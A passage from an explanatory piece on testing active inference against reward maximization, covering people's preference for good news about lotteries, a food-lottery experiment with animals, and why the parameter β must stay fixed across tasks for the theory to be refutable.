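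The formula for expected free energy implies more than a general liking for information. It assigns equal value to good and bad news, which people don't seem to do. In 2018, Caroline Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Tali Sharot found that people were more eager to learn the result of a lottery in advance when it was likely to be favorable. An active inference model could accommodate this by giving good news itself a high log preference, but preferences would then play much the same role as rewards do in reward maximization.

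The lottery between nuts and berries is another test. The experimenter would have to offer it only once to each animal, because an animal tired of nuts might choose berries for variety, and a reward that depends on recent meals can explain that. If hungry animals often turned down a guaranteed favorite food for a chance of something they liked less, that would be hard to explain with a reward for food alone.

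Both tests depend on β, which sets how much information is worth compared with food. A researcher who can choose a new β for every experiment can fit almost any result. In the snack example, the squirrel looks if β is less than about 1.4 and eats if it is more. The theory is much easier to refute if β has to stay the same for an animal that is equally hungry in two tasks. The researcher could then estimate β from how much food the animal gives up for useless information in the first task, and use it to predict how often the animal will explore in the second.
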